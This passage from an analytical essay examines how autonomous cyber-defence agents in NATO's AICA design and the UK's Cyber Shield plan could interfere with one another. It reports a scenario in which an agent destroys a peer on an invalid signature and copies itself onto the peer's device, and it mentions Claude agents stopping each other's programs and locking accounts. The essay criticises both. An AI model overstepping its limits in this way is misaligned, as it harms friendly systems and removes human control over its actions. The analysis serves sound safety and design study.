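On a military or national network, a defensive agent would regularly meet agents from other units or organisations, and would need a reliable way to tell which to believe and whose orders to follow. Two plans propose teams on this scale. A NATO research group has designed agents to protect military vehicles and networks, and the British government wants agents to defend the country's critical infrastructure. Neither team exists yet, so the plans show what their designers expect and which problems they have left for later.

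### NATO's malware hunters

NATO set up its group in 2016. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (2019) describes the resulting design and revises a first version from 2018. Kott, Théron and colleagues assume that enemy malware will get into NATO's networks, and that jamming or radio silence will often cut a vehicle off from the experts who could remove the malware. A crew would lack the skill and time to do it, and a drone has no crew. Software on the vehicle therefore has to find and destroy the malware by itself.

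An AICA has five main functions. It senses its surroundings, plans and selects a response, carries it out, learns from the result, and collaborates with other agents, a command centre or a person. To collaborate, an agent finds others, checks their identity and asks what services and computing power they can offer. It can then propose a task, which another agent may accept, reject or counter with its own proposal.

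Most of this last function is only an outline. Kott and colleagues leave the negotiation process, the message protocol and how agents raise an alarm to later research. They also leave open how agents should revise a joint plan that is already under way. Their roadmap reaches collaboration between agents only in its third phase, after about five years of work on other abilities. That phase ends when a team repairs a compromise that no single agent could handle. A team that passes this test could still do damage that none of its members would do alone.

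In one of the group's examples of coordination, malware enters a parked vehicle through maintenance equipment and moves from the control system to the battle management system. The agents in those systems raise the alarm, so the agent in the radio system refuses any unusual change, and the malware fails to take over a radio channel. The agents then isolate their own systems and begin repairs. Isolation does little harm in a parked vehicle, but in a moving one it could cut the driver off from navigation and radio at the same time. Kott and colleagues recognise that agents may have to continue a mission with reduced capabilities, which means someone has to decide which systems stay connected.

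### Swarms, cohorts and useful surprises

The agents can take orders from a master agent or negotiate as equals. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) calls a team of equals a swarm and a hierarchy a cohort. A team without a master has no single point of failure, and members that lose contact can keep protecting their part of the system, but communication and joint decisions are more complicated. The perimeter game showed a similar trade-off, since short radio range hurt the commander team most. Kott and colleagues recommend neither form.

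Theron and colleagues expect such teams to show emergent behaviour, meaning performance that the agents' individual goals and rules do not spell out. They see this mainly as an advantage, because unpredictable results could disrupt enemy software. Malware can plan around a response it can foresee. But the team's owner cannot foresee an emergent response either, and Theron and colleagues also require the team as a whole to be safe and reliable. The two aims are compatible only if the unpredictability is confined to harmless choices. A swarm can place its decoys unpredictably without harming the defenders, but an unpredictable choice of which server to isolate could stop a friendly operation.

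The need for stealth also makes coordination harder. AICAs hide from malware, disguise their messages as ordinary traffic and may have to give up collaboration to avoid detection. The Claude agents in Anthropic's experiment also disguised their programs, and their peers assumed an attack. An AICA from one NATO country could mistake another country's agent for malware for the same reason. Shared cryptographic keys would let two agents prove their identity once they have made contact. However, the design allows an agent to become undiscoverable when the danger is high, which is also when other agents will be most suspicious of hidden programs.

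### Twenty-eight seconds with Blue-17

Kott and colleagues reprint a scenario by De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott in which three agents, Blue-17, Blue-19 and Blue-23, each guard one device, such as a phone. They report to a command node, Blue-C2, but the enemy is disrupting communications. Red-35 is enemy malware. The times are hypothetical and only show the order of events.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
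| 0.1 | Red-35 enters Blue-17's device |
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks Blue-C2 for instructions |
| 3 | Having heard nothing, Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 5 | Both peers receive the question |
| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting for an answer |
| 12 | Blue-17 diverts Red-35 into a decoy system |
| 23 | A reply from Blue-23 arrives, with an invalid signature |
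| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23 |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 puts a copy of itself on Blue-23's device |

Blue-17 has not determined whether Red-35 is malware, so it first takes the cautious step of moving the program somewhere it can be monitored. Waiting for Blue-23's reply would have left Red-35 free for another 11 seconds.

The second decision is much rasher. Blue-17 concludes from the invalid signature that Blue-23 *may* be compromised, then acts as if this were certain. But Blue-23 might have used an old key, the message might have been damaged on the way, or the enemy might have sent it in Blue-23's name. An enemy who cannot forge a valid signature can still send an invalid one, and under this rule that could be enough to make Blue-17 destroy a healthy defender. The agents' encrypted message format and disguised channels would make this harder, though not impossible for an enemy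 who had captured one of the devices.

Destroying Blue-23 also seems to break a rule in the main part of the same document, which allows destructive actions only on the computer where the agent runs. The mismatch may exist because the scenario comes from a separate journal article.

If Blue-23 had sent a valid reply, it might have advised leaving Red-35 undisturbed while other agents traced who was controlling it. Blue-17 would already have been acting on its own plan for 11 seconds when this advice arrived, and the architecture does not yet specify how the two agents should agree on a new plan.

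### If both peers had acted too

In the scenario, the peers only answer. If they instead followed Blue-17's procedure of asking, waiting and then acting alone, they might treat a compromised agent as Blue-17 treated Blue-23. Blue-17 took 11.8 seconds from its first suspicion to its first action. The peers receive Blue-17's message at 5 seconds, so at the same pace they would act at 16.8 seconds.

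1. At 5 seconds, both peers learn that Blue-17's device has probably been compromised. The agent on it may be compromised too, so each peer asks Blue-C2 what to do and hears nothing.
2. At 12 seconds, Blue-17 traps Red-35 in the decoy and begins to watch it.
3. At 16.8 seconds, both peers overwrite Blue-17, each with a copy of itself.
4. One copy replaces the other, or both run on the same device. Each copy starts in its initial state, so neither knows that the decoy exists or that Red-35 is inside it.

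The team has now erased the only defender that had found the intruder. This is miscoordination, since all three agents shared the goal of removing Red-35, and a message that Red-35 was contained would have stopped the peers. But such a message is least likely to arrive when the enemy is jamming the network. The group's rule against destructive action on other computers would have protected both Blue-17 here and Blue-23 in the original scenario, without any communication. Under that rule, however, an agent that really has been compromised also stays in place until someone with authority can reach it.

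Agents can also do harm together when their messages get through. In another of the group's examples, Agent A concludes that a service on its device is malicious and warns Agent B, which runs the same service. B may stop the service immediately, finish its current work first, negotiate with A over who does what, or ignore the warning. Each response is sensible when only two agents are involved. But if A warns ten agents and they all stop the service immediately, nobody can use it. If A was mistaken, one false alarm has shut down a healthy service everywhere.

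### Defenders that copy themselves

Blue-17's last step, copying itself to another device, has a well-known precedent in a worm called Nachi (also known as Welchia). In August 2003, another worm, Blaster, spread between Windows computers through a flaw in the operating system. Days later, Nachi began to enter computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It then sent short test messages to large numbers of addresses to find more computers to enter, and the combined traffic overloaded networks.

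A program can help each computer and still harm the network. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each copy tests 300 addresses a second with 100-byte messages. One copy would then send 240,000 bits a second, about a quarter of 1 per cent of the capacity of a link that carries 100 million bits a second. A thousand copies behind that link would send 240 million bits a second, more than twice its capacity. This overload is the sum of the copies' traffic, so it is not emergent behaviour in the strict sense, but an engineer who tested one copy would see a cleaner computer and hardly any extra traffic, and would still miss the problem.

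Kott and colleagues reject the comparison with earlier proposals for "good viruses". Their agent would copy itself only in exceptional circumstances, and only between friendly computers that have authorised it. They add that in war, commanders must weigh any drawback against the death or destruction that might follow if no agent were available. Requiring authorisation answers the objection that Nachi entered computers without permission. It also partly answers the objection about traffic, because an AICA would send a copy to a known device without having to search for one. But authorisation does not limit how many agents copy themselves at once, and a battlefield network under jamming has little spare capacity.

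De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott take the danger of runaway copying seriously, and cite the Morris worm and Stuxnet, which both spread further than intended. They suggest that a certain number of devices should have to approve each copy, and that an agent should delete itself if it ends up outside its own network. The first safeguard would probably have stopped Blue-17 from copying itself, because it had received nothing from Blue-19 or Blue-C2 and could not reach any other agent for approval. An agent that needs approval to copy itself will often be unable to do so in the conditions NATO wants it for.

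### The UK's Cyber Shield

The British plan concerns networks that are mostly connected but belong to many owners. Security minister Dan Jarvis outlined the idea in April 2026. According to SecurityWeek, Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, presented it in a lecture on 27 May, and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added details on 7 July.

The plan pairs red agents, which probe systems for weaknesses, with blue agents, which defend those systems. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists six capabilities the NCSC considers necessary. The right-hand column below gives the coordination problem each would raise.

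| Capability | Problem between agents |
|---|---|
| Reliable, explainable agents that can safely change live systems | A change that is safe alone may clash with another agent's change |
| Federated agents with a secure way to cooperate | Agents must know whose instructions take priority |
| Automated discovery and repair of weaknesses | One organisation's red agent may look like an attacker to another's blue agent |
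| Sharing of insights between organisations | A mistaken report may reach every member |
| Scanning of important UK internet addresses | Little, since scanning changes nothing on the systems |
| Rapid national action, such as blocking malicious domains | One wrong entry may cut off a service everywhere at once |

A hospital's agent that receives the same warning from five organisations needs to determine whether all five detected the threat or one detected it and the other four passed it on. The Patriot batteries' matching tracks posed the same problem.

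The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that national scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and that the NCSC thinks some functions need significant research progress. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the plan is for agents to first identify weaknesses and threats, then repair them automatically, and later share what they learn and contain breaches. This order is sensible for a team because agents that only look for problems cannot undo each other's work. However, early success will reveal little about how the agents behave once they can act.

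The timetable is loose. According to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*, Keast-Butler said the system would be operational within five years, which would mean by 2031. The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) describes this as a hope. In its July plan, the NCSC promised to "test, iterate, scale", starting with government and critical sectors, but The Record found no dates in the plan.

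### Caution from the same agency

Eleven weeks after publishing the plan, the NCSC warned organisations not to rely on agentic defence yet. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, began *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026) with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. Martin (2026) sets out the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

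Automated tools do well when there is a clear signal of success. Attackers have one, because a break-in either works or doesn't, but defenders often don't. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, whereas defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect, where a bad firewall rule can cause the disruption they wanted to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that takes down the company's systems.

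The point about success applies even more to teams. The two agents that fought over server 7 each met a clear measure of success, yet customers could not use the server. A measure for the whole team would have to cover everything the owner wants from the system, which is much harder to write down.

Chismon's conclusion is too strong if it covers every defensive action. Amazon's programs shift traffic away from failing machines all day without human approval, and a person could not keep up with them. The NCSC's advice also allows for such automation, provided organisations judge each action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these criteria, diverting Red-35 into a decoy is fairly safe, but overwriting Blue-23 is not. Isolating server 7 once would also pass, since it affects one machine and is easy to reverse. The problem arises from what another agent does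 next, so an organisation that scores actions one at a time will miss it unless "predictability" includes other agents' responses.

Other official guidance is similarly cautious. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, written jointly by the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies, describes human oversight as essential and the security fundamentals as more important than AI. In August 2026 the NCSC also urged organisations to run autonomous agents in sandboxes (sealed-off environments), supervise them and tightly restrict their access (reported in Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Tight restrictions limit the damage one agent can do, but they do less to stop two agents from working against each other, which may happen even when each stays within its own narrow permissions.

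### What the critics say

Most published criticism of Cyber Shield concerns the state of the networks it would defend. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would prevent defence at machine speed, and that without better data and governance the agents might amplify existing weaknesses. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said that most breaches come through weak passwords and misconfigured systems, which an AI agent might not flag. A critic in SecurityBrief UK cited the National Audit Office's finding that nearly a third of government IT is outdated, and added that an agent cannot repair a system nobody knows exists.

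The NCSC had already conceded part of this criticism in the July plan, where its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the project "faces significant delivery challenges" and that government could not build or run it alone. Pete Luban of AttackIQ partly defended the project, arguing that organisations must fix basic weaknesses but cannot wait for AI-driven attacks to mature before they adapt. It is uncertain how urgently they need to do so. Martin noted in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

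Computer Weekly and ITPro together quote four critics, none of whom asks what happens when the agents interfere with one another. Luban comes closest, saying that the biggest challenge will be getting government and companies to share intelligence in a form they can trust and act on. Old equipment also makes interference more likely, because an agent with a poor view of a network can less easily tell another agent's repair from a fault.

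### Who decides when two agents disagree?

Suppose a software supplier's update server starts distributing malware, and an agent acting for the whole country blocks the server's address. A hospital's laboratory machines need files from that server every morning. The hospital's agent has orders to keep the laboratory open, so it finds another route to the files. The national agent then blocks the new route. Both agents are following legitimate orders, but the orders conflict, and better information would not resolve that.

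It is unclear from the published accounts whose decision would prevail. Computer Weekly reports that agents may either run national operations on behalf of the UK or work under the control of individual organisations, while ITPro reports that they run national operations under the control of individual organisations. The hospital could refuse the block under ITPro's account, but perhaps not under Computer Weekly's. Computer Weekly adds that owners, government bodies or regulators may all set the limits within which agents work, but gives no order of priority among them.

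NATO's agents at least have a chain of command. Blue-C2 could rank their orders in advance, or settle a dispute whenever the agents could reach it. But a network shared by several countries may have several commands, and a common architecture would let their agents exchange messages without establishing whose orders take priority. Blue-17 also had to act because it heard nothing from its command, so a ranking would help only if the agents had already stored it.

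British agents would usually be able to reach someone, but the hospital and the national operator may have no common superior who can respond within minutes. Chismon's requirement that a person be accountable for each action is also harder to apply when two organisations are involved. The hospital's manager can be accountable for keeping the laboratory open and the national operator for blocking the malware, but nobody is responsible for what the two agents do to each other. Chismon acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy, and in September the NCSC promised a research agenda on the subject.

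## What the cases have in common, and how far such failures can be predicted

Six of the seven cases include a failure that can be compared with the others. The seventh, the pair of plans by NATO and the UK, has none because neither team exists yet. Amazon's outage takes up two rows because its DNS programs and its health checkers failed in different ways.

| Case | Shared goal? | How the defenders affected each other | Trigger | What stopped it |
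|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot batteries, 2 April 2003 | Yes | Each report of a missile made the others more credible | The system classed an F/A-18 as a missile | Nothing in time |
| Amazon's DNS programs | Yes | One installed an old plan while another was deleting it | One program fell behind | Engineers restored the records |
| Amazon's health checkers | Yes | Removals and late checks took more capacity away | Network settings arrived late | Engineers switched off automatic failover |
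| Iberian power plants | Partly: each relay protects its own plant | Each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest | High voltage on a lightly loaded grid | Nothing before the blackout |
| CAGE Challenge 4, with a supervisor | Yes | The supervisor gave orders to busy agents | No check for whether an agent was free | Making the supervisor wait |
| Perimeter game, independent team | Yes | Several defenders chased the same intruder | More intruders than the team could afford to double up on | An auction, in most episodes |
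| Claude agents converting one program | No | They stopped each other's programs and locked accounts | Incompatible orders | A truce with newer models; often a lockout or nothing with older ones |

### Causes that recur

Some of the defenders acted on outdated information, as Amazon's slow Enactor did when it installed its old plan. Whether a reading is too old to use depends on how fast the rest of the team changes things. A ten-second-old reading is fresh if the other defenders act once an hour, but useless if they act every second.

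The defenders also affected one another through something they shared, such as a grid's voltage or a data centre's spare capacity. A defender could observe the effect of another's action this way but not the reason for it, as when server 7 went silent.

Shared errors explain the Patriot case, part of the Amazon case, and the case in which four copies of one language model mistook disguised drones for birds. Extra team members did not protect against these errors.

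Finally, no defender in the table saw the whole system. A wider view helps only if it includes information that can show when the members are wrong, and the Patriots' coordination centre had no such information.

### Differences that matter for prediction

Predictions can be less accurate for a failure that unfolds over hours, like Amazon's, than for one that takes half a minute, like Spain's, because people can correct the slower one while it is happening. They can also be less accurate when the system can be stopped safely, as Amazon's DNS programs could but a Patriot battery could not.

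The cases also differ in whether anyone could have read the defenders' rules beforehand. People could have read the rules of Amazon's programs and the Spanish relays, even if no single person had collected them all. Nobody could have done this for the trained CAGE agents, whose rules are spread over thousands of numbers, or for the Claude agents, which made up some of their rules on the day.

The evidence from deployed systems covers only accidents, because none of the three real incidents involved an attacker trying to set the defenders against each other. There was an enemy in Iraq, but nothing suggests that it caused the false tracks.

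### When corrections add up

The oldest tool for prediction is stability analysis, which works out whether a disturbance fades or grows. Suppose *N* defenders watch one quantity, such as how far traffic is from its target, and each corrects a fraction *k* of the error it sees. Together they correct *Nk* of the error *e*, so after one round the error is

*e* − *Nke* = (1 − *Nk*)*e*.

Each round multiplies the error by 1 − *Nk*. The error dies out only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, so *Nk* must be between 0 and 2. The table shows what happens to an error of 100 when *k* is 0.6.

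| Defenders | Multiplier | Error after one to four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 40, 16, 6, 3 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −20, 4, −1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −80, 64, −51, 41 |
| 4 | −1.4 | −140, 196, −274, 384 |

Two defenders settle the system faster than one. Three still settle it, but slowly, and adding a fourth identical defender makes the swings grow. The pair that kept halving and doubling the web shop's traffic limit was exactly on the boundary between settling and growing swings. Each defender corrected the whole error, measured in doublings, so *Nk* was 2, the multiplier was −1, and the swings stayed the same size.

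Delay makes the limit stricter. If every reading is one round old, the defenders correct the previous error instead of the present one:

*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *Nk* · *e*(*t* − 1).

We can solve this by assuming that the error is multiplied by some number *z* each round. This gives *z*² − *z* + *Nk* = 0, whose two solutions multiply to *Nk*. When *Nk* exceeds a quarter, the solutions are complex numbers of equal size, √(*Nk*), and the error swings with an amplitude that changes by that factor each round. The swings shrink only if *Nk* is below 1. If *k* is 0.6, they shrink with one defender but grow with two, because *Nk* is then 1.2. With two defenders, an error of 100 stays at 100 for one round because neither has seen it yet, then becomes −20, −140, −116, 52 and 191.

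The limit falls to about 0.62 when readings are two rounds old and to about 0.45 when they are three rounds old, so at three rounds even a single defender with a *k* of 0.6 fails. A team can therefore pass its tests on a quiet day and become unstable during an incident, when monitoring slows down, as Amazon's health checks did.

This can happen even when the defenders take different kinds of action. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) describes a company that rents two virtual servers and shifts traffic every minute towards the less loaded one. Without the company's knowledge, the provider that owns the hardware also adjusts each processor's speed every minute, raising it when the processor is busy and lowering it when it is idle. If server 1 is slightly overloaded, the company moves traffic away from it just as the provider speeds it up. Server 1 is then underloaded by more than it was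 overloaded, so the company and the provider both react more strongly in the other direction. Either controller would be stable alone, but together they eventually make all the traffic jump back and forth between the servers, which halves the system's capacity.

Ford called the example contrived and the paper speculative. The paper's more lasting point is that control theory usually assumes a "master system architect" who can describe every loop, while cloud companies keep their control rules secret from one another. A security team that buys products from four vendors has the same problem. It can count the defenders, but it may not know *k* for any of them, or even which readings they share.

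Ford's related proposal for shared errors is to graph what each service depends on and calculate reliability from the graph. Suppose a company stores its data with two services that each fail 0.5 per cent of the time for their own reasons, and both use a network that fails 0.1 per cent of the time. If the company assumes the services are independent, it will expect to lose access to both at once about 0.0036 per cent of the time. The true figure is about 0.10 per cent, nearly thirty times as high, and almost all of it comes from the network. The same calculation works for ten defenders that rely on one language model or one list of malicious addresses, provided somebody knows about the shared dependency.

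LLM agents fit the stability equation poorly because they have no fixed *k*, but they can still oscillate. In *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Model has not Succeeded* (2024), language models steered several agents across a map, and 77 per cent of the failures came from agents that began to oscillate in one area. The result shows that agents can oscillate without a numerical control rule, but because those models are now old, it does not show how often current ones would.

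### Why nobody can compute the best plan for a team

There is also no efficient general method for computing a team that coordinates perfectly, as Bernstein and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), a paper first presented in 2000. They studied teams acting over a limited number of steps, using the Dec-POMDP, a model of agents with partial views that researchers also use for CAGE Challenge 4. With as few as two agents, finding the best plan is NEXP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem whose answer may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. No method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Unlike many results of this kind, this one does not depend on the unproved assumption that P differs from NP.

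The difficulty comes from how quickly the number of possible plans grows. Suppose each of two defenders can either isolate a server or wait, and after each step gets one of two readings, alert or quiet. A plan names an action for every possible history of readings. Over three steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories, so each defender has 2⁷ = 128 plans and the pair has 16,384 combinations. Over four steps the pair has about a billion combinations, and over five about 4.6 billion billion. By comparison, an episode of CAGE Challenge 4 has five agents and 500 steps.

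A lone defender also faces many histories, but it can condense them into a probability for each state of the network and plan from those probabilities. They are not enough for a member of a team, because its best action also depends on what its teammates will do, and that depends on observations of theirs that it does not know.

This result concerns finding the best plan. Predicting what a particular team will do is easier, because engineers can simulate the team repeatedly. A thousand runs take a thousand times as much computing as one, however hard it would be to find a better team. If 3,000 runs produce no failure, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails under the simulated conditions. That is useful for common failures but much less so for Amazon's timing error, which Howard thought a test might miss in a million runs.

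The result also describes the worst case. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) identifies easier classes of problem, some of them solvable in a reasonable time, in which each agent's actions and readings concern only its own part of the system. Separating defenders in this way makes the team easier to plan for and to predict. But two defenders that can both change server 7 are not separate, even if they are assigned different jobs.

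In practice, every large team follows an approximate plan, and nobody can measure how far that plan falls short of the best one. Engineers therefore have a reason to test the team they have, though its failures may still be predictable.

### What 260 configurations predict

Building a simulator of a team takes time. A formula that predicted a team's performance from a few measurements would be quicker, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to find one in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine language models on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same total computing budget. One model was no longer available for two of the task sets, which left 260 configurations.

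| Layout | Average success | Turns of reasoning per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent agents, results simply joined | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised: agents debate | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralised: one agent coordinates | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid: a coordinator plus direct messages | 45.2% | 44.3 |

On average, teams did no better than single agents, but the results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, where agents could study filings and news separately, using a team with a coordinator instead of a single agent raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, using a team of independent agents lowered the success rate from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent.

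The formula accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in success among configurations that Kim and colleagues had held back from the fitting. It was better at ranking layouts, and picked the best one for 87 per cent of the held-back cases, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. However, a much simpler version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36 per cent of the variation, so measuring how the agents coordinated added almost nothing to the prediction of absolute success. The most robust finding is that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of the tasks.

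Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate, from the text that agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the amplification figure did not by itself help to predict success.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows how to predict a team's failure rate when its agents err independently. Suppose four agents work on separate parts of a task, each gets its part wrong 5 per cent of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The team then fails 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5 per cent of the time, 3.7 times as often as one agent. A team of *n* agents can never fail more than *n* times as often as one. A coordinator that catches three-quarters of the mistakes lowers the four-agent team's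 failure rate to 4.9 per cent. The calculation does not apply when agents cause each other's mistakes, as happened with Amazon's health checkers.

Kim and colleagues' results are a reasonable guide to choosing a layout for a group of agents that investigates an alert and writes a report. They are much less informative about agents that act on a live system, because wrongly isolating a server changes what every other defender sees. In financial analysis, a wrong answer does not change the accounts that the next agent reads.

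### How a false statement spreads through a team

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the mistakes that agents pass to each other. They treat a false statement, such as "the update server is infected", much as epidemiologists treat a disease. Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* currently relies on the statement. In each round, a teammate that relies on it passes it to agent *i* with probability β, if agent *i* reads that teammate's output. An agent that already relies on the statement drops it with probability δ. This gives

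*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product runs over all the teammates *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The square bracket is the probability that at least one of them passes the statement on.

While few agents rely on the statement, their number is multiplied by about 1 − δ + βρ each round, so an error that starts with a few agents spreads if βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ, the spectral radius of the network of who reads whom, measures how strongly messages circulate. It is 1 if each agent reads one neighbour in a ring, and *n* − 1 if all *n* agents read each other.

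For four defenders with an invented β of 0.1 and δ of 0.2, the factor in a ring is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the error fades. If all four read each other, the factor is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and the same error grows. As with *Nk*, testing one agent could provide some of the values needed, but the outcome depends on how the team is connected.

The experiments showed no such safety margin. In a decentralised team, the best fit had a β of 0.37 and a δ of only 0.025, and coverage, the average share of agents relying on the false statement, reached 98 per cent. In a centralised team, coverage reached 100 per cent and δ was zero, meaning that agents almost never dropped the statement. Coverage was 92 per cent in teams arranged in layers, or 82 per cent if agents within a layer also exchanged messages.

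This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that centralised teams contained errors best. The likely reason is that a coordinator can stop its subordinates' mistakes by checking their work, but if it accepts a false statement itself, it passes that statement to everyone, as the Patriots' coordination centre did.

The model's ability to predict failures is still largely unproven. Xie and colleagues chose β and δ to match the curves they had already observed, which shows that the equation can describe how an error spreads. A prediction would need values measured beforehand, ideally on a small team and then tested on a larger one. The growth test can also be wrong about a one-way chain with no loops, where ρ is zero. It predicts that an error will fade, but under the full equation the error can reach the last agent.

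Other evidence also suggests that contact between agents causes many of the mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed group attempts at tasks in medicine, coding, finance and other fields. Many failures appeared only after the agents saw each other's answers, and most came from poor correction or premature agreement rather than from isolated mistakes in the opening round. The study covers only failures, so it cannot show how often contact corrected a mistake.

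### Catalogues of failures

Another approach is to collect failures and sort them, as aviation investigators do. Cemri and Pan (2025) and their co-workers did this for 1,642 traces, or complete records of LLM agents working together. They found 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

- about 44 per cent came from the design of the system, for instance when an agent disobeyed its task or did not know when to stop;
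- about 32 per cent came from misalignment between agents, as when one ignored what another had told it;
- about 24 per cent came from missing or faulty checks of the result.

The systems failed on between 41 and 86.7 per cent of their tasks. This range comes from research frameworks working on test problems with models that are now old, although *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) quotes it as a failure rate "in production". The proportions are probably more durable than the rates, though better models may have changed them too.

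The catalogue also depends on which teams were studied. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), these teams shared a coordinator and a workspace. Some of the 14 failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, cannot occur among agents that each keep their own records. Such agents have other problems, such as failing to discover that a teammate has the ability a task requires. Security products from different vendors are more like this second kind of team.

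Sorting thousands of traces by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models can assign different causes to the same team failure, even when given the same output and definitions. Failed runs also often finish without any error message. A company that relied on automatic labels could therefore get exact failure counts that are attributed to the wrong causes.

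A larger difficulty is that a catalogue of past failures doesn't predict what will go wrong in a particular team. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who make this criticism, wrote down five predictions about how different ways of coordinating would affect the accuracy of forecasts, then tested them with one Claude model on 100 questions from a prediction market. Three of the five results were in the predicted direction. That is weak support, since five coin tosses give three or more heads half the time, and the differences between pairs of layouts were too small to be statistically reliable. Still, few studies of agent teams publish their predictions before testing them, and the field needs more that do.

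### Testing in stages

If engineers cannot yet predict from theory how a team will behave, their remaining option is to give it authority gradually and watch. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the Gradient Institute, recommends testing in stages, from simulation to live deployment, that slowly increase how much harm the agents could do. During these stages, engineers also study records of real operation, compare the team with a baseline such as the existing process, and have people try to make it fail.

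Reid and colleagues judge tests of LLM agents by their validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to measure and whether its results hold up in the real world. No single test has much validity, so they want several imperfect tests to agree before the next stage begins. They apply this approach to six kinds of failure, including cascading mistakes, agents that conform to each other's errors, and a "monoculture" of similar models that fail on the same input.

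In the web shop, the security and availability agents might first run on a copy of the network, then watch the real one and record what they would have done, then control one unimportant server, and finally control all ten. The recording stage is popular because it is safe, but it would miss the trouble with server 7, because engineers can observe an interaction only when at least one agent acts. If the security agent only records that it would have isolated the server, the server keeps answering and the availability agent has nothing to repair.

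Adding defenders one at a time can also mislead engineers. In the stability example, a trial with two defenders goes better than a trial with one, which seems to justify adding two more. Engineers who measured the multiplier, and not just whether the system settled, would see it fall from 0.4 to −0.2 with the second defender. If each further defender also lowers it by 0.6, it will be −1.4 with four, and the system will not settle. Staged testing works best when each stage produces a measurement that engineers can use to predict the next.

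Trials also have to be long. If agents handle 300 incidents in a trial without a clash, the true rate of clashes could still be as high as 1 per cent, which would mean 100 clashes a year at a company with 10,000 incidents a year.

Reid and colleagues assume that one organisation controls all the agents. The Gradient Institute's August 2026 report covers agents that work across organisational boundaries, where staging is harder to arrange. In the example of the national agent and the hospital laboratory, neither side could run a joint trial without the other's consent, and each might update its agent the day after it ended.

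### Known engineering faults, or something harder?

Many engineers would say that none of these cases is mysterious. Rushby (2013), in *Emergent Misbehavior*, says that such failures are probably just unexpected rather than emergent. On this view, people call a behaviour emergent only until they can explain it as an ordinary consequence of the parts and their connections. Nolan (2019), in *Complex*, points out that people often say "complex" when they mean "complicated", and that with enough effort one can at least potentially understand a complicated thing. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, add that researchers identified the central coordination problems decades before language models existed. The difference now is that agents get their roles and exchange their messages in ordinary language, which nobody has formally checked.

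The incidents largely support this position. Younas reproduced Amazon's timing error with a small model and a standard tool. The danger of identical voltage thresholds and the weakness of confirmation from a radar with the same fault both follow from simple arithmetic. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) likewise calls behaviour emergent if one cannot deduce it from the individual components. This leaves open the possibility that someone who also knows how the components interact could deduce it.

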